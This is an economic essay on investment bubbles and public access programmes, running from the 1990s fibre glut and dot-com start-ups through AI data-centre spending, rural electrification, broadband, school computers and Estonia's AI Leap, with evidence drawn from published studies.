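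The internet was also still a small part of the long-distance business, which mostly carried telephone calls and private company lines. Total demand grew about fourfold between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001. Odlyzko estimated in *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth* that potential capacity grew about 500-fold over the same period. Companies had laid enough cable to increase the miles of fibre fivefold, and better equipment let each fibre carry about 100 times as much. Without the better equipment, capacity would have grown roughly in line with demand, so most of the glut came from technical progress that the builders themselves were paying for.

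Deseret News reported in 2001 that the price of a ten-year contract for a line able to carry nearly 600 conversations had fallen from $12 million in 1999 to $1.8 million. By 2002 only 2.7 percent of American fibre was in use, according to a figure Dreazen quoted from the research firm TeleGeography.

That famous percentage exaggerates the waste. Most of the cost of laying a cable is digging the trench, so companies put in far more fibre than they needed while the trench was open (Compound Semiconductor, *Debate rages over fiber glut*). The telephone company Qwest said that lighting a fibre, or connecting the equipment that sends signals through it, cost one to two times as much as laying it (Shread 2001, *Telecom Shakeout, Part II*). Dark fibre was therefore partly a cheap option to expand later. Estimates of use also varied with the method. Merrill Lynch put the share of capacity in use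 at 3 percent in 2001 and 10.7 percent in 2002 (Lightwave, *Is too much fiber not enough?*).

### Global Crossing, WorldCom and the cables they left

Global Crossing, founded in 1997, laid cables under the Atlantic and then around the world. It filed for bankruptcy on January 28, 2002, with debts of $12.4 billion and assets of $22.4 billion on its books, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global Crossing Purchase Effort Dies*. The Taipei Times (2002) reported that two Asian companies agreed that August to buy a majority stake for $250 million, a third of what they had offered in January for a bigger share.

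The company had not believed the story about traffic. Odlyzko (2023), in *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*, a discussion among network engineers, recalls that its business plan assumed demand would double each year, which was about right. But the company wrongly expected rivals to struggle to get undersea fibre, cable-laying ships and permits. Competitors who believed in astronomical growth got them and flooded the market with capacity. An investor who forecasts demand correctly can still lose everything if others overestimate it and build too much.

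WorldCom filed for bankruptcy in July 2002 with more than $100 billion in listed assets, the largest American bankruptcy until then. Accounting fraud that eventually came to about $11 billion hastened its fall, so the fibre glut was only part of the cause. Its network kept running, and the company came out of bankruptcy in 2004 as MCI, which Verizon bought in 2006. Level 3, a rival whose own shares had lost more than 95 percent of their value, bought Global Crossing in 2011 for about $3 billion including debt.

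There is surprisingly little evidence for the common claim that cheap leftover fibre made online video possible. Odlyzko had the impression, from talking to people in the industry, that much of the fibre from around 2000 was never used because better fibre came on the market. Carriers had commonly buried four conduits and filled only one, and in at least some cases they later pulled the better fibre through the empty ones. However, an engineer in the same discussion thought that most of the old long-distance fibre should still work with modern equipment. Communications of the ACM describes miles of 1990s fibre that nobody ever connected, even as companies lay new cable elsewhere. Cheap bandwidth certainly helped users, but much of the fall in its price came from better equipment, and there is no good count of how much of the old fibre ever carried traffic.

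### Webvan, Amazon and "get big fast"

Internet start-ups needed far less money than cable companies, but many also built ahead of demand. Their backers believed in a strategy known as "get big fast". They expected the first company in each market to win customers before rivals arrived, spread its costs over huge sales, and become impossible to dislodge, so they were willing to wait for profits.

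Webvan, an online grocer, agreed in 1999 to pay about $1 billion for 26 automated warehouses, within weeks of opening its first in Oakland, California. It went bankrupt in July 2001 after losing more than $800 million. Amazon also put growth before profit and lost $1.4 billion in 2000. But Amazon could post books across the country from a few warehouses and add more as sales grew, while Webvan needed enough orders in each city to keep an expensive building and a fleet of vans busy. Amazon had also raised about $670 million by selling bonds in February 2000, weeks before the stock market began to fall. Amazon made its first annual profit in 2003.

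Unlike Webvan, the New York grocer FreshDirect patiently refined its business from one site in Queens instead of chasing quick, unprofitable growth, according to strategy+business' *Lessons of the Last Bubble*. It was still delivering twenty years later. Three well-known companies cannot show how start-ups typically fared.

*Was there too little entry during the Dot Com Era?* (Goldfarb, Kirsch and Miller, 2006) uses the files of one venture capital fund, which had received business plans from over a thousand hopeful companies. Most never got money from this fund or any other, so the sample avoids the usual bias towards famous successes and disasters. The analysis covers 788 internet ventures that had opened a website with something for sale. In 2004, 48 percent were still offering their service, either on their own or under a new owner.

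Internet companies did not die unusually fast by the standards of young industries.

| Industry | Period | Share of firms leaving per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | 1900–1909 | 15% |
| Tyres | 1905–1920 | 10% |
| Tyres, during the shakeout | 1921 | 30% |
| Television makers | 1950–1952 | 15% |
| Penicillin | 1943–1954 | 5.6% |
| Internet ventures in the sample | 2000–2004 | 14% |

Survival is a weak measure of success, since even a tiny business with a working website counts. Another 205 internet ventures never launched, and counting them as failures would cut the survival rate to about 38 percent. Even so, the popular belief that nearly all internet ventures failed is wrong.

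Ventures with outside investors were no more likely to survive than the rest, even though venture capitalists are supposed to pick better companies and help them. Goldfarb and colleagues suspect that the "get big fast" strategy cancelled out this advantage. They also cite Hendershott, who found that each dollar of venture capital put into internet firms between 1995 and 2000 was worth $1.80 on average at the end of 2001. Almost all of that gain came from a handful of companies that investors had backed by 1997. People who copied them in 1999 mostly did badly.

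Goldfarb and colleagues modeled how sensible investors could all make the same mistake. Each venture capitalist has a rough private hint about whether a new company should be large or small, and can see what the others have chosen but not yet how those choices turned out. After several large bets in a row, investors follow the others whatever their own hints suggest, so each new bet adds no information. Economists call this a cascade. In the internet boom, it lasted until the Christmas season of 1999, when online shops sold plenty but still failed to make money.

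The model also explains why funding dried up instead of moving to better projects. Investors in venture funds see failures but cannot tell a reckless plan from a modest one, so they withdraw from both. New commitments to internet venture funds fell from $15.1 billion in the last quarter of 1999 to $283 million in the third quarter of 2001. Goldfarb and colleagues conclude that the boom may have produced too few internet companies. Someone with a good plan for a small business would have stayed out in 1999, thinking a large company already controlled the market, and could not have raised money in 2001. The high survival rate fits this idea but does not prove it, because nobody can count the companies that people decided not to start.

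### Whether bubbles are useful

The economist Carlota Perez gave the best-known defence of bubbles in her 2002 book *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital*. In her account, speculators pay for the networks that a new technology needs, a crash ruins many of them, and the wider economy uses the networks for the next few decades. The argument has some logic, because investors tend to put too little into a network whose social return is well above its private return, and excessive optimism can make up the shortfall.

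Odlyzko (2008), in *Technology manias*, considered the roughly $100 billion spent on long-haul fibre in the 1990s boom a waste, apart from some indirect benefits. But he judged the internet start-ups a great success for society, because the value of Yahoo alone had more than paid for all the failures. His estimate that $10 billion to $20 billion was invested in the start-ups looks low, given that investors promised $15.1 billion to internet funds in a single quarter. Even if the true figure was several times higher, though, the few companies that survived and grew large would probably have covered the losses.

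People also learned from failed start-ups, much more than they learn from laying a second redundant cable along the same route. Mick Mountz, who had worked at Webvan, saw how much it cost to pick groceries off shelves and went on to found Kiva Systems, which made robots that bring the shelves to the worker. Amazon bought Kiva in 2012 for $775 million.

The main weakness in the case for bubbles is that somebody might have built the useful part anyway. Global Crossing planned its first Atlantic cable on realistic assumptions, so the project was justified without a mania. Companies could also have laid better fibre if they had waited. A crash also harms people who did not speculate. Noam (2006) reports that the telecommunications industry ran up over $1 trillion in debt worldwide, that network companies then halved their investment, and that the industry's research withered. In 2015, many of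 the French technology workers who had started their careers in the boom were still earning less than their peers.

A bubble is most likely to be useful when it pays for durable things that others can adapt, or for experiments that differ from one another. Spending on duplicate networks based on the same bad forecast meets neither condition.

### Spending, debt and demand in AI data centres

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. They expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year. That is a little over 2 percent of American GDP, although some of the money goes abroad or into things like Amazon's warehouses. Odlyzko estimates that the entire American telecommunications bubble cost about 1.5 percent of a year's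 GDP.

Until recently these companies paid for nearly all of this out of profits, which made a collapse like Insull's unlikely. But the broker CSC Financial calculated that their cash spending on investment rose 108 percent in the year to the third quarter, while the cash from their operations rose 10.4 percent, according to 中金在线's *中信建投：AI算力投入与商业化形成联动 继续看好网安、国产GPU及SaaS* (2026). Of the four, only Microsoft still covered its investment with cash from operations.

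Companies have to borrow to fill such gaps, and some of the debt does not appear in their own accounts. In October 2025 Meta sold $30 billion of bonds. It also arranged about $27 billion for a Louisiana data centre through a joint venture that is 80 percent owned by funds run by investment firm Blue Owl. Meta rents the building and has promised to compensate the investors, within limits, if it leaves early and the site has lost value. This arrangement is much simpler than a 1920s pyramid, but it also puts debt in a separate company whose safety depends on the same business.

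Demand looks far stronger than it did for fibre in 2001. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue grew by 103 percent at Google's cloud business, 48 percent at Microsoft's Azure and 39 percent at Amazon's, according to 中财网's *北美云厂商资本开支暴增 AI基建链迎来强催化* (2026). Microsoft cut its spending plan by $5 billion, but Fitzgerald attributes the cut to suppliers delivering capacity late, so it does not point to a glut.

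Sales to other AI companies are weaker evidence of demand than sales to final users. OpenAI agreed in October 2025 to buy $250 billion of Azure services, but much of its money has come from investors. UUNet made a related mistake in the 1990s. Vint Cerf, an internet pioneer who worked for UUNet's owner, WorldCom, told Dreazen that UUNet's growth figures honestly reflected the orders it was getting, and many of those orders came from internet providers who were themselves expanding because others were optimistic.

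Even if demand is strong today, there could be a glut later. The fibre companies' cables ended up mostly unused because each fibre came to carry 100 times as much data. Cheaper AI computing has so far led to more use, and that may continue, but a data centre's owner is relying on use growing faster than efficiency.

### How long an AI chip keeps its value

When a company buys a machine, it spreads the cost over the years it expects to use it, a practice called depreciation. Suppose 60 percent of the four companies' 2026 spending, or about $440 billion, goes on chips and servers. If the equipment lasts six years, the cost is about $73 billion a year. If it lasts three, the cost is about $146 billion a year, and reported profits are much lower.

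The investor Michael Burry, known for betting against American mortgages before 2008, thinks the companies assume too long a life for their hardware. According to *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026), he estimates that the largest companies will understate depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replied in November 2026 that better software keeps old hardware productive for longer. The companies have also disagreed with each other. In January 2025 Amazon cut its estimate for some servers from six years to five, while Meta raised its own to five and a half.

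Chips can run for longer than three years. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, notes that big cloud companies retired earlier generations after seven to nine years, for reasons other than failure. At one American research computing centre, staff replaced only 0.36 percent of one type of Nvidia chip a year and 0.82 percent of a newer type. The second figure is based on about two failed chips over five months, so it is weak evidence of how chips wear in their fifth or sixth year.

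A working chip can still be worth very little. For example, an old chip that earns $1 an hour and costs 30 cents an hour to run is worth keeping if the site has electricity to spare. But if the site has none to spare, and a new chip could use the same electricity to earn $5 an hour at a full cost of $3.50, the owner makes more by replacing the old one. Zeoli argues that chips earn most of their money early, while the usual accounting spreads their cost evenly over the years.

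Prices are the best evidence of how fast AI chips lose value. *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast* (Duprey, 2026) reports that the rents customers pay for older chips count against Burry's warning. But those rents come from a time of shortage, and bandwidth also looked valuable in 1999, two years before the price of the $12 million contract fell to $1.8 million.

Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, finds the companies' estimates reasonable and blames the accounting rules instead. American rules do not require a company to depreciate the parts of a large asset separately, and a company that changes its estimate of an asset's life adjusts depreciation only for future years. Rajgopal adds that the fact that old chips still work does not prove that the accounts are right or that the investment earns enough. On current evidence, Burry's three-year life looks too short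 for accounting purposes, but six years of useful service would not by itself make the spending profitable.

Even nine years is short compared with the other things that a boom leaves behind.

| Asset | Likely working life | What a later owner could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 5 to 9 years | Sell cheap computing until newer chips displace them |
| Optical fibre | 20 years or more | Light it with newer equipment |
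| Buried conduits | Several decades | Pull better fibre through them |
| Data-centre buildings | Several decades | Install newer chips, perhaps after changing the cooling |
| Grid connections and substations | Several decades | Supply power to any large user |

Companies sold capacity on undersea fibre cables in 25-year contracts, and Odlyzko argued that, with traffic doubling every year, such a contract was useful for about three years. But a cable's owner could multiply its capacity by changing the equipment at each end, whereas a chip's owner has to buy another chip to get more.

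If demand for AI computing fell short for five years, most of the chips bought in 2026 would be near the end of their useful lives by the time demand recovered. In the meantime, anyone who could use them would benefit from cheap computing. The buildings and power supplies would last, as the empty conduits did, but they account for the smaller part of the spending. Their value to a later owner would also depend on their location. A grid connection near a city could serve factories or homes, but one built for a remote data centre might have no other use.

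## Publicly funded access: power lines, broadband and school computers

Private investors built power stations and fibre networks where they expected enough paying customers. Until the mid-1930s, they mostly did not expect enough on American farms. A mile of line could serve 50 to 200 customers in a city but only about three in the country, according to *Short- and Long-Run Impacts of Rural Electrification* (Lewis and Severnini, 2017). An industry association that tried out twelve rural lines in 1923 lost $8,000 on a $94,000 investment. Governments have since paid to bring electricity, the internet and computers to people whom private companies left out. This changed how people worked in some places, but in others little changed after the equipment arrived.

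### Loans to farm cooperatives

In 1930 about 85 percent of nonfarm homes in America had electricity, but fewer than 10 percent of farms did. President Franklin Roosevelt created the Rural Electrification Administration in May 1935 to lend money for rural lines. Private utilities could borrow, but many thought the low rates the agency required them to charge would make the lines unprofitable. About 90 percent of the money went to cooperatives, which are non-profit companies owned by their customers.

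*Flip the Switch* (Kitchens and Fishback, 2013) describes how a group of farmers got a loan from the Rural Electrification Administration. They marked the line's route on a county map, registered a cooperative, got permission to cross people's land and negotiated a wholesale price for electricity. Wholesale power accounted for about three-quarters of a borrower's payments, so the agency turned down projects whose supplier charged too much. Each farmer risked only a $5 membership fee, although private utilities sent people to local meetings to suggest that farmers risked more. The agency also trained managers and bookkeepers. Its engineers redesigned the lines, which helped cut the cost from $2,000 a mile to $850.

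A typical project used a $230,000 loan to build 250 miles of line for 800 customers, or just under $290 each. Over 25 years at 3 percent interest, each customer's share was about $16.50 a year. At the 6 percent that private lenders usually charged, it would have been $22.50. Kitchens and Fishback value the subsidy at 18 to 26 percent of the loans. Because borrowers repaid almost everything, taxpayers lost much less than that, but they had carried a risk that private lenders would have charged for.

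By 1940 the programme had connected more than 956,000 farms. Kitchens and Fishback compared 1,377 counties with fewer than 20,000 people to see whether farming did better in the 1930s where the agency had lent more. They allowed for each county's starting conditions, its distance from the existing grid and its money from other New Deal programmes. The average loan, $77 per farm in 1967 prices, raised farm output by 5.4 percent per farm and 3.1 percent per acre. It also raised the value of land and buildings by almost 5 percent, but shops and factories gained little. Farming had not yet recovered from the Depression, so in many counties the farm gains meant a smaller fall rather than a rise.

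The average loan was about $32 per farm in the money of the time, enough to connect roughly one farm in nine. If only the newly connected farms benefited, their output per acre must have risen by more than a quarter within about four years to produce these effects, which is a lot to expect from lights, pumps and small motors. The agency may have lent more in places that were recovering faster anyway. Kitchens and Fishback found no such head start in the 1920s, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule out differences that began in the Depression.

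### What the lines were worth by 1960

Lewis and Severnini studied a longer period, 1930 to 1960, and used a different source of variation, the opening of more than 600 large power plants. A county near a new plant could get electricity more cheaply. Companies chose the sites for their coal, cooling water or river gradients. A typical plant produced about ten times as much electricity as all the rural customers around it could have used, so rural demand is unlikely to have influenced its location.

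When power plants opened closer to a county, more of its people stayed on farms and in farm work. A typical improvement in access (one standard deviation) raised agricultural employment by 4 percent and property values by 2 percent but did not change wages. Lewis and Severnini infer from land prices that a farm household would have given up 41 percent of its annual income for electricity, about half of it for a better home rather than a more productive farm. The Rural Electrification Administration estimated that running water saved a family of five 300 hours and 350 miles of walking a year, savings that would not have appeared in farm output.

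The 41 percent figure is hard to believe because it implies that electricity was worth twice as much each year as the farmland. The method attributes the entire effect of a nearby power plant on land prices to electricity, and Lewis and Severnini acknowledge that the plants may have attracted other investment. But the lines would have been worth building even if the benefit was much smaller. In 1990 prices, the estimated benefit was about $3,000 a year per household, and a mile of line cost $7,200. With three farms to the mile, each farm's share was $2,400, or about $140 a year over 30 years at 4 percent interest. One-tenth of the estimated benefit would still have covered that share twice over, though wiring, appliances and power cost extra.

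Because land prices rose and wages did not, landowners probably gained the most. About two-fifths of American farmers were tenants in 1935, and a tenant might have paid for electric light through a higher rent.

As in the Swiss districts that electrified early, the effects of getting electricity early lasted after other places had it too. By 2000, American counties that had got electricity early had 16 percent more people than similar counties that got it late. The growth was near cities, where housing became more expensive and farm jobs disappeared as suburbs spread. In remote counties, Lewis and Severnini find a lasting expansion of farming instead. Much of the suburban growth was probably a transfer from other places, since a family that moved to an early-electrified county in 1965 would otherwise have settled in another suburb.

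### Ten years of electricity in rural Rwanda

Rwanda ran one of the world's largest grid extension programmes, and the share of households with electricity rose from 6 percent in 2009 to 54 percent in 2023. Masselus, Ankel-Peters and colleagues (2024), in *10 Years After*, surveyed 820 households in 41 rural communities up to ten years after the power line arrived. Households within 50 metres of the line could connect for $93, and 82 percent of them had done so, compared with only 51 percent of households in the communities as a whole.

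Households that connected used very little electricity. They bought an average of 8.1 kilowatt-hours a month, about enough to run five 10-watt bulbs for five hours a night, and half used 4 or less. Lewis and Severnini's figure for an average American household is 40 times the Rwandan average. Only 23 percent of connected households owned any appliance besides lamps, phones and radios, and 4.5 percent used an appliance to earn money. Few new kinds of business appeared, although 29 percent of communities had a welder. Only 9 percent of tailors had an electric sewing machine.

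Low consumption understates the benefit somewhat, because a modern LED lamp gives as much light as an old bulb while using much less power. Most households said they were satisfied with their connection, but small solar panels could have provided the same lighting and phone charging at a lower cost. Delay does not explain the result either. Masselus and colleagues matched 174 of the households to utility records and found that consumption peaked in the first years after connection and then declined. Among a wider set of 147,074 rural households, average consumption was also low and did not grow over time. American farms, by contrast, showed gains within five years.

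Masselus and colleagues had no comparable group of villages without electricity, so they describe how people used it rather than measuring its effect on their incomes. Lee, Miguel and Wolfram (2020) did measure such effects in an experiment in Kenya, offering rural households connections at randomly chosen prices. Demand fell sharply as the price rose, though Lee and colleagues note that unreliable supply and a lack of credit may have held demand down. The households that connected used little power, and the researchers found no meaningful effects on income, health or schooling in the medium run.

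### Broadband in Norway and Africa

Norwegian firms around 2000 already had computers, so a faster connection was useful immediately. Akerman, Gaarder and Mogstad (2015), in *The Skill Complementarity of Broadband Internet*, studied a public programme that extended broadband in stages because funding was limited. Some municipalities therefore got access years before others for reasons that had little to do with their firms' prospects. When coverage in a municipality rose by 10 percentage points, the wages of college-educated workers rose by roughly 0.2 percent, while those of workers with little education fell slightly.

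The productivity figures followed the same pattern. Broadband seemed to help skilled workers with analysis and other non-routine tasks, and to replace unskilled workers in routine ones. The average effect on a firm does not show this difference, and a government that funded broadband to help its least educated workers would have been disappointed. Norway could afford to compensate these workers, but the broadband programme did not itself do so.

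The first results from Africa were more encouraging for people with less schooling. *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa* (Hjort and Poulsen, 2019) covers the undersea cables that arrived around 2010. Telecommunications companies had paid for most of them, sometimes with help from governments and development banks. Places close to the main cables on land could use the new capacity at once, so Hjort and Poulsen compared employment there with employment farther away, before and after each undersea cable reached the coast. Across three sets of surveys covering 12 countries, employment in the connected places rose by 3 to 13 percent. Skilled jobs grew most, but less educated workers gained too.

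David Roodman re-examined the study in a 2024 comment and found that most of its results did not hold up. They depended on how the researchers placed survey respondents on the map and on defining connected areas narrowly, as those within 500 metres of a cable. Most of the surveys do not record locations that precisely, so the study may have counted some people as connected who were not. The gains could still be real, but the Norwegian result is much stronger evidence.

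### Computers for schools and homes

With computers, researchers can often compare children who got access with similar children who did not. Four studies of quite different programmes mostly report effects in standard deviations. A fall of 0.2 standard deviations would take a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 42nd percentile.

| Programme | Who was compared | What changed | Effect on school results |
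|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, classroom computers, 1994–96 | Schools with and without funding | Teachers used computers more in lessons | Fourth-grade maths about 0.2 lower, no gain in Hebrew |
| Romania, €200 vouchers for home computers, 2008 | Families just below and just above the income limit | Many more children had a computer at home | Grades roughly 0.25 to 0.33 lower |
| United States, the E-rate subsidy, from 1998 | California schools with different subsidy rates | 66% more classrooms with internet by 2000 | No measurable effect |
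| Peru, One Laptop per Child, from 2009 | Randomly chosen rural schools and others | Computers per pupil rose from 0.12 to 1.18 | No measurable effect in maths or language |

The State Lottery funded the Israeli programme and did not pick schools at random, so Angrist and Lavy (2002), in *New Evidence on Classroom Computers and Pupil Learning*, adjusted for differences between the schools. Many of their estimates are imprecise, and the pupils took the tests in 1996, when teachers were still getting used to the computers. But the computers had a clear cost, which Angrist and Lavy calculated to be about that of one extra teacher per school each year.

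*Home Computer Use and the Development of Human Capital* (Malamud and Pop-Eleches, 2011) compared Romanian families just above and just below the income limit for a computer voucher. The comparison was cleaner because these families were otherwise much alike. Children whose families received a voucher got lower grades but became better at using computers, and may have improved at abstract puzzles. They mostly used the computers for games. The losses were smaller where parents set rules about homework.

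The American E-rate programme paid 20 to 90 percent of a school's internet costs, with the highest rates for schools in poor areas. Goolsbee and Guryan (2006), in *The Impact of Internet Subsidies in Public Schools*, found that it got classrooms online, especially in cities. Their data end in 2000, two years after the subsidy began, so they could not have detected benefits that took longer to appear.

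The Peruvian research does not have that weakness. Peru gave out more than 800,000 small, sturdy laptops that the non-profit One Laptop per Child had designed for poor countries. After 15 months, Cristia, Ibarrarán and colleagues found no improvement in maths or language, and only inconclusive signs of better general reasoning. A ten-year follow-up by Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, *Laptops in the Long Run*, used administrative records for 531 schools. The pupils got better at using computers, but they were no more likely to finish secondary school or enter university, and there were some signs that they moved through the grades more slowly. The teachers had received some training, but their digital skills had not improved and they made little use of the laptops in lessons.

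Better computer skills were therefore the most consistent benefit. They have some value, but the German pencil study shows why we can't assume that employers will pay much more for them.

### The BBC Micro and Tiger Leap

Two school programmes have a far better reputation than any in the table, but the evidence for them is much weaker. In 1981 the BBC, Britain's public broadcaster, put its name on a home computer made by Acorn, a small company, and produced television programmes, books and courses on how to program it. The government paid half the price of a British-made computer for each secondary school and ran a separate programme that trained teachers and produced teaching materials. The BBC had expected to sell about 12,000 machines, but Acorn sold roughly 1.5 million.

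Many British programmers say they started on a BBC Micro, and *The Legacy of the BBC Micro*, a 2012 report by Tilly Blyth for the innovation charity Nesta, collected such accounts. These are anecdotes from people who did well. Other home computers of the time, such as the Sinclair Spectrum, sold in the millions without public backing, so many of the same teenagers might have learned to program anyway. The clearest economic legacy was an unplanned one, a new processor that Acorn designed with its profits and whose descendants now run most of the world's mobile phones. This was not a return on education, although sales generated by Britain's schools programme helped to fund the work.

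Estonia's Tiger Leap began in 1997 and put computers and internet connections into every school. Its foundation matched what local governments spent, and 4,000 teachers received training in the first year, according to The Borgen Project, a charity that campaigns against poverty. Estonia later became known for online public services and strong school results. An interviewee in *AI Leap 2025*, from the government-backed e-Estonia, claims that Tiger Leap's "impact is still apparent". That impact is hard to isolate because every school took part, leaving no Estonian schools for comparison, and the country was also introducing digital identity cards, online tax returns and many other reforms. Tiger Leap may well have helped, but no study seems to show by how much.

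### What people needed besides access

Access to a technology is often worth little without complementary investment in the skills, equipment and working methods that make it productive. Let *Y*(*a*, *c*) be the result a person or school achieves, where *a* is 1 with access to the technology and 0 without it, and *c* is 1 with the complementary investment and 0 without it. Access and the other investment are complements if

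*Y*(1, 1) − *Y*(0, 1) > *Y*(1, 0) − *Y*(0, 0).

In words, access adds more when the other investment is already there. The Peruvian experiment measured something close to the effect of access without that investment, and found none. This does not prove that the effect is large when the investment is there, because laptops might also have done little in schools with excellent training.

*Engaging Teachers with Technology Increased Achievement, Bypassing Teachers Did Not* (Beg, Lucas and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments in Pakistan that used similar educational videos. In one, teachers received training and showed the videos in their lessons, and maths and science scores rose by about 0.3 standard deviations in four months. In the other, pupils got the material on personal tablets, and their scores fell by about 0.4 standard deviations. Since the videos were similar, the difference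 probably came from what the teachers did with them, though the experiments took place in different schools.

Good software can help pupils learn. In Delhi, Muralidharan, Singh and Ganimian (2019) offered pupils free places at after-school centres, where a program adjusted its questions to each child's level and an assistant taught small groups. Maths scores rose by 0.37 standard deviations in four and a half months. The trial tested the software and the extra teaching together, so it doesn't show exactly how much each contributed.

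American farmers of the 1930s already had several of the things that make electricity useful, including water to pump, cows to milk, chicks to keep warm and a way to sell what they produced. Federal agencies lent households money for wiring and appliances, so even poor families could buy an electric iron or a pump. Most Rwandan households could afford only lamps and a phone charger, and ten years later they had bought little more. Norwegian firms had computers and skilled staff, while American counties whose firms invested in the internet without such advantages saw little growth in wages.

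Income could explain the electricity results just as well, since richer people buy more appliances and can pay for more power. Kitchens and Fishback point out that incomes in many rural American areas were then no higher than those in developing countries today, but Rwanda is poor even for a developing country. A better test would be to offer appliance loans in only some newly connected villages.

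The longer the equipment lasts, the later the other investment can come. A power line works for decades, so a village that has no use for motors in the first ten years can still benefit if incomes rise later. This is the best argument for extending the grid early, though Rwanda's results suggest the wait may be very long. A school laptop wears out in about five years, so the money is wasted unless teachers learn to use it before then.

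### Estonia's AI Leap

Schools face a different problem with AI, because pupils got access without any public programme. In early 2024, 90 percent of Estonian upper secondary pupils had used AI for learning, according to *Tehisaru ajastul ei tohi ükski õpetaja jääda üksi* (2026), an article in Õpetajate Leht, the country's newspaper for teachers. Ten months later, 47 percent of teachers had still never used it in their work.

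Estonia responded with AI Leap, named after Tiger Leap. *AI Leap*, a case study published on Apolitical, a network for public servants, describes a pilot year that covered all 154 upper secondary schools, about 20,000 pupils and 4,900 teachers. The budget was €4 million, or about €160 per pupil or teacher, and the education ministry and private partners each paid half. Teachers had access to paid versions of ChatGPT and Gemini from August 2025 and met in groups to compare what worked. Pupils had to wait until late January 2026, partly because schools had no legal basis for using AI in lessons until parliament changed the law in December.

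The pupils' app runs on ChatGPT but behaves differently. If a pupil asks for an essay about Greek gods, the app first asks what the essay is for and whether the pupil is short of time. Estonian educational psychologists drew up 19 criteria for a good tutor, such as getting pupils to explain their reasoning, and the developers adjust the app when it doesn't meet them.

Teachers have been keener than pupils. By March 2026, 71 percent of teachers had activated their accounts, as had 7,700 pupils. Just under half of those pupils, or fewer than one in five of all pupils, used the app each week. PyTorchKR's *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of an OpenAI report on its work with governments, describes an end-of-year survey. Of the 828 teachers who replied, 794 had used AI at work, and those who gave an estimate thought it saved them an average of 1.8 hours a week. The app scored only 3.07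 out of 5 in 182 ratings, and far more people would have advised against it than recommended it.

Low use may not be a failure, since the programme was not trying to increase use for its own sake and a pupil who wants a finished essay will prefer an ordinary chatbot. But an app cannot improve the learning of pupils who avoid it. For Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru* (2026), a writer interviewed 33 pupils and teachers at five schools and found that some schools lacked basic skills, with people unable to create an account. Five schools are too few to show how common this was.

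Nobody has yet published results on what the pupils learned. The University of Tartu is running a large randomised trial with Stanford University and OpenAI, using standardised tests and pupils' chat records, and Apolitical expected findings by the end of 2026. Estonia extended AI Leap across general and vocational education in the 2026/27 school year without waiting for those findings, according to Eurydice's *Estonia AI Leap initiative enhance learning and teaching*. Because OpenAI supplies the underlying model and is also helping with the trial, independent researchers should be able to check the data. In its own report, OpenAI advises governments to commission evaluations that suppliers cannot veto, and accepts that accounts, usage and satisfaction are not evidence of learning.

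### Kazakhstan, and early evidence on learning

Kazakhstan has also started with teachers, on a much larger scale. More than 84,000 educators there have completed training, and 90 percent call ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's version for education, useful. These are OpenAI's figures, reported in Quantum Zeitgeist's *900 Million Weekly Users Drive OpenAI’s Education Expansion*. They show that the training reached educators and that they liked the product, but they don't measure pupils' results.

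Experiments elsewhere show why that information matters. A randomised school trial by researchers at the University of Pennsylvania suggested that benefits for teachers do not automatically reach their pupils, according to an education blogger's discussion of it in *AI Can Make Teachers More Productive. But What About The Students?* (Pedro, 2026). Time saved on preparing lessons helps a class only if the teacher spends it on something that helps pupils learn.

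An experiment in Türkiye gave pupils access to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, for maths practice. This improved their practice results by 48 percent with the ordinary interface and by 127 percent with a version designed as a tutor, according to Historia1Imagen's *Digital Education Outlook 2026* (2026), which reproduces a summary of an OECD report. In a later exam without AI, pupils who had used the ordinary interface did 17 percent worse than pupils who had never had AI, according to the original study by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues. The tutoring version largely prevented this loss, but its users still did no better than the group that had never had AI. Today's models are far more capable, which could make them better tutors or make it easier to skip the work.

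Guidance from teachers may help. In a 2026 survey of 5,000 pupils in ten European countries by the think tank ThinkYoung, 79 percent had used AI for homework but only 47 percent had been shown how. Among pupils without guidance, 36 percent let AI do assignments for them, compared with 18 percent of pupils with guidance. Schools that offer guidance may differ in other ways, so the survey cannot show that guidance caused the whole difference. A country could test this cheaply by training teachers in randomly chosen schools first, since most pupils already have the technology.

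## Public research and technical standards

The school programmes bought machines that already worked. Governments also fund research and back technical standards, the shared rules that let one maker's equipment work with another's, before anyone knows which design will succeed. They can pay for several rival designs and drop the disappointing ones, or put all their money behind one. In computing, American agencies mostly paid for several, while Japan's most famous research programme of the 1980s chose one. The American approach did better, though there were exceptions on both sides.

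### Why testing matters as well as variety

Suppose a government wants a new kind of computer. A prototype costs $20 million to test, the full system costs another $200 million to build, and a working system is worth $500 million to the country. Each design has a 30 percent chance of working, and the prototype shows whether it does.

| What the government does | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Builds one design without testing it | −$50m |
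| Tests one design and builds it only if it works | $70m |
| Tests four designs that could fail for different reasons, and builds one that works | $148m |
| Tests four designs that all depend on the same doubtful assumption | $10m |

Testing a single design first improves the result by $120 million, because the government can stop if the prototype fails. Testing three more designs adds $78 million if each design's chance of working is independent of the others'. If all four will work or fail together, the government spends $60 million on the extra tests and learns nothing more.

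An email system is more useful when everyone can reach everyone else, so keeping four incompatible networks running for decades would waste much of their value. People eventually have to settle on one network, but it is hard to know when to do so.

### American money for computing research

Federal spending on computer science research grew from less than $10 million in 1960 to almost $1 billion in 1995, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). Adjusted for inflation, it rose from $180 million in 1976 to $960 million in 1995. The Defense Department supplied about 60 percent of the money in those years, and the National Science Foundation about 20 percent.

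In 1950 the government spent three times as much on computing research and development as companies did. By 1979 it paid for only 15 percent of the total. But most company spending goes toward turning known ideas into products. Excluding that development work, the government still funded about 40 percent of computer research in the early 1980s. It also paid for roughly 70 percent of research in university computer science departments and supported many of the graduate students who later taught there or started companies.

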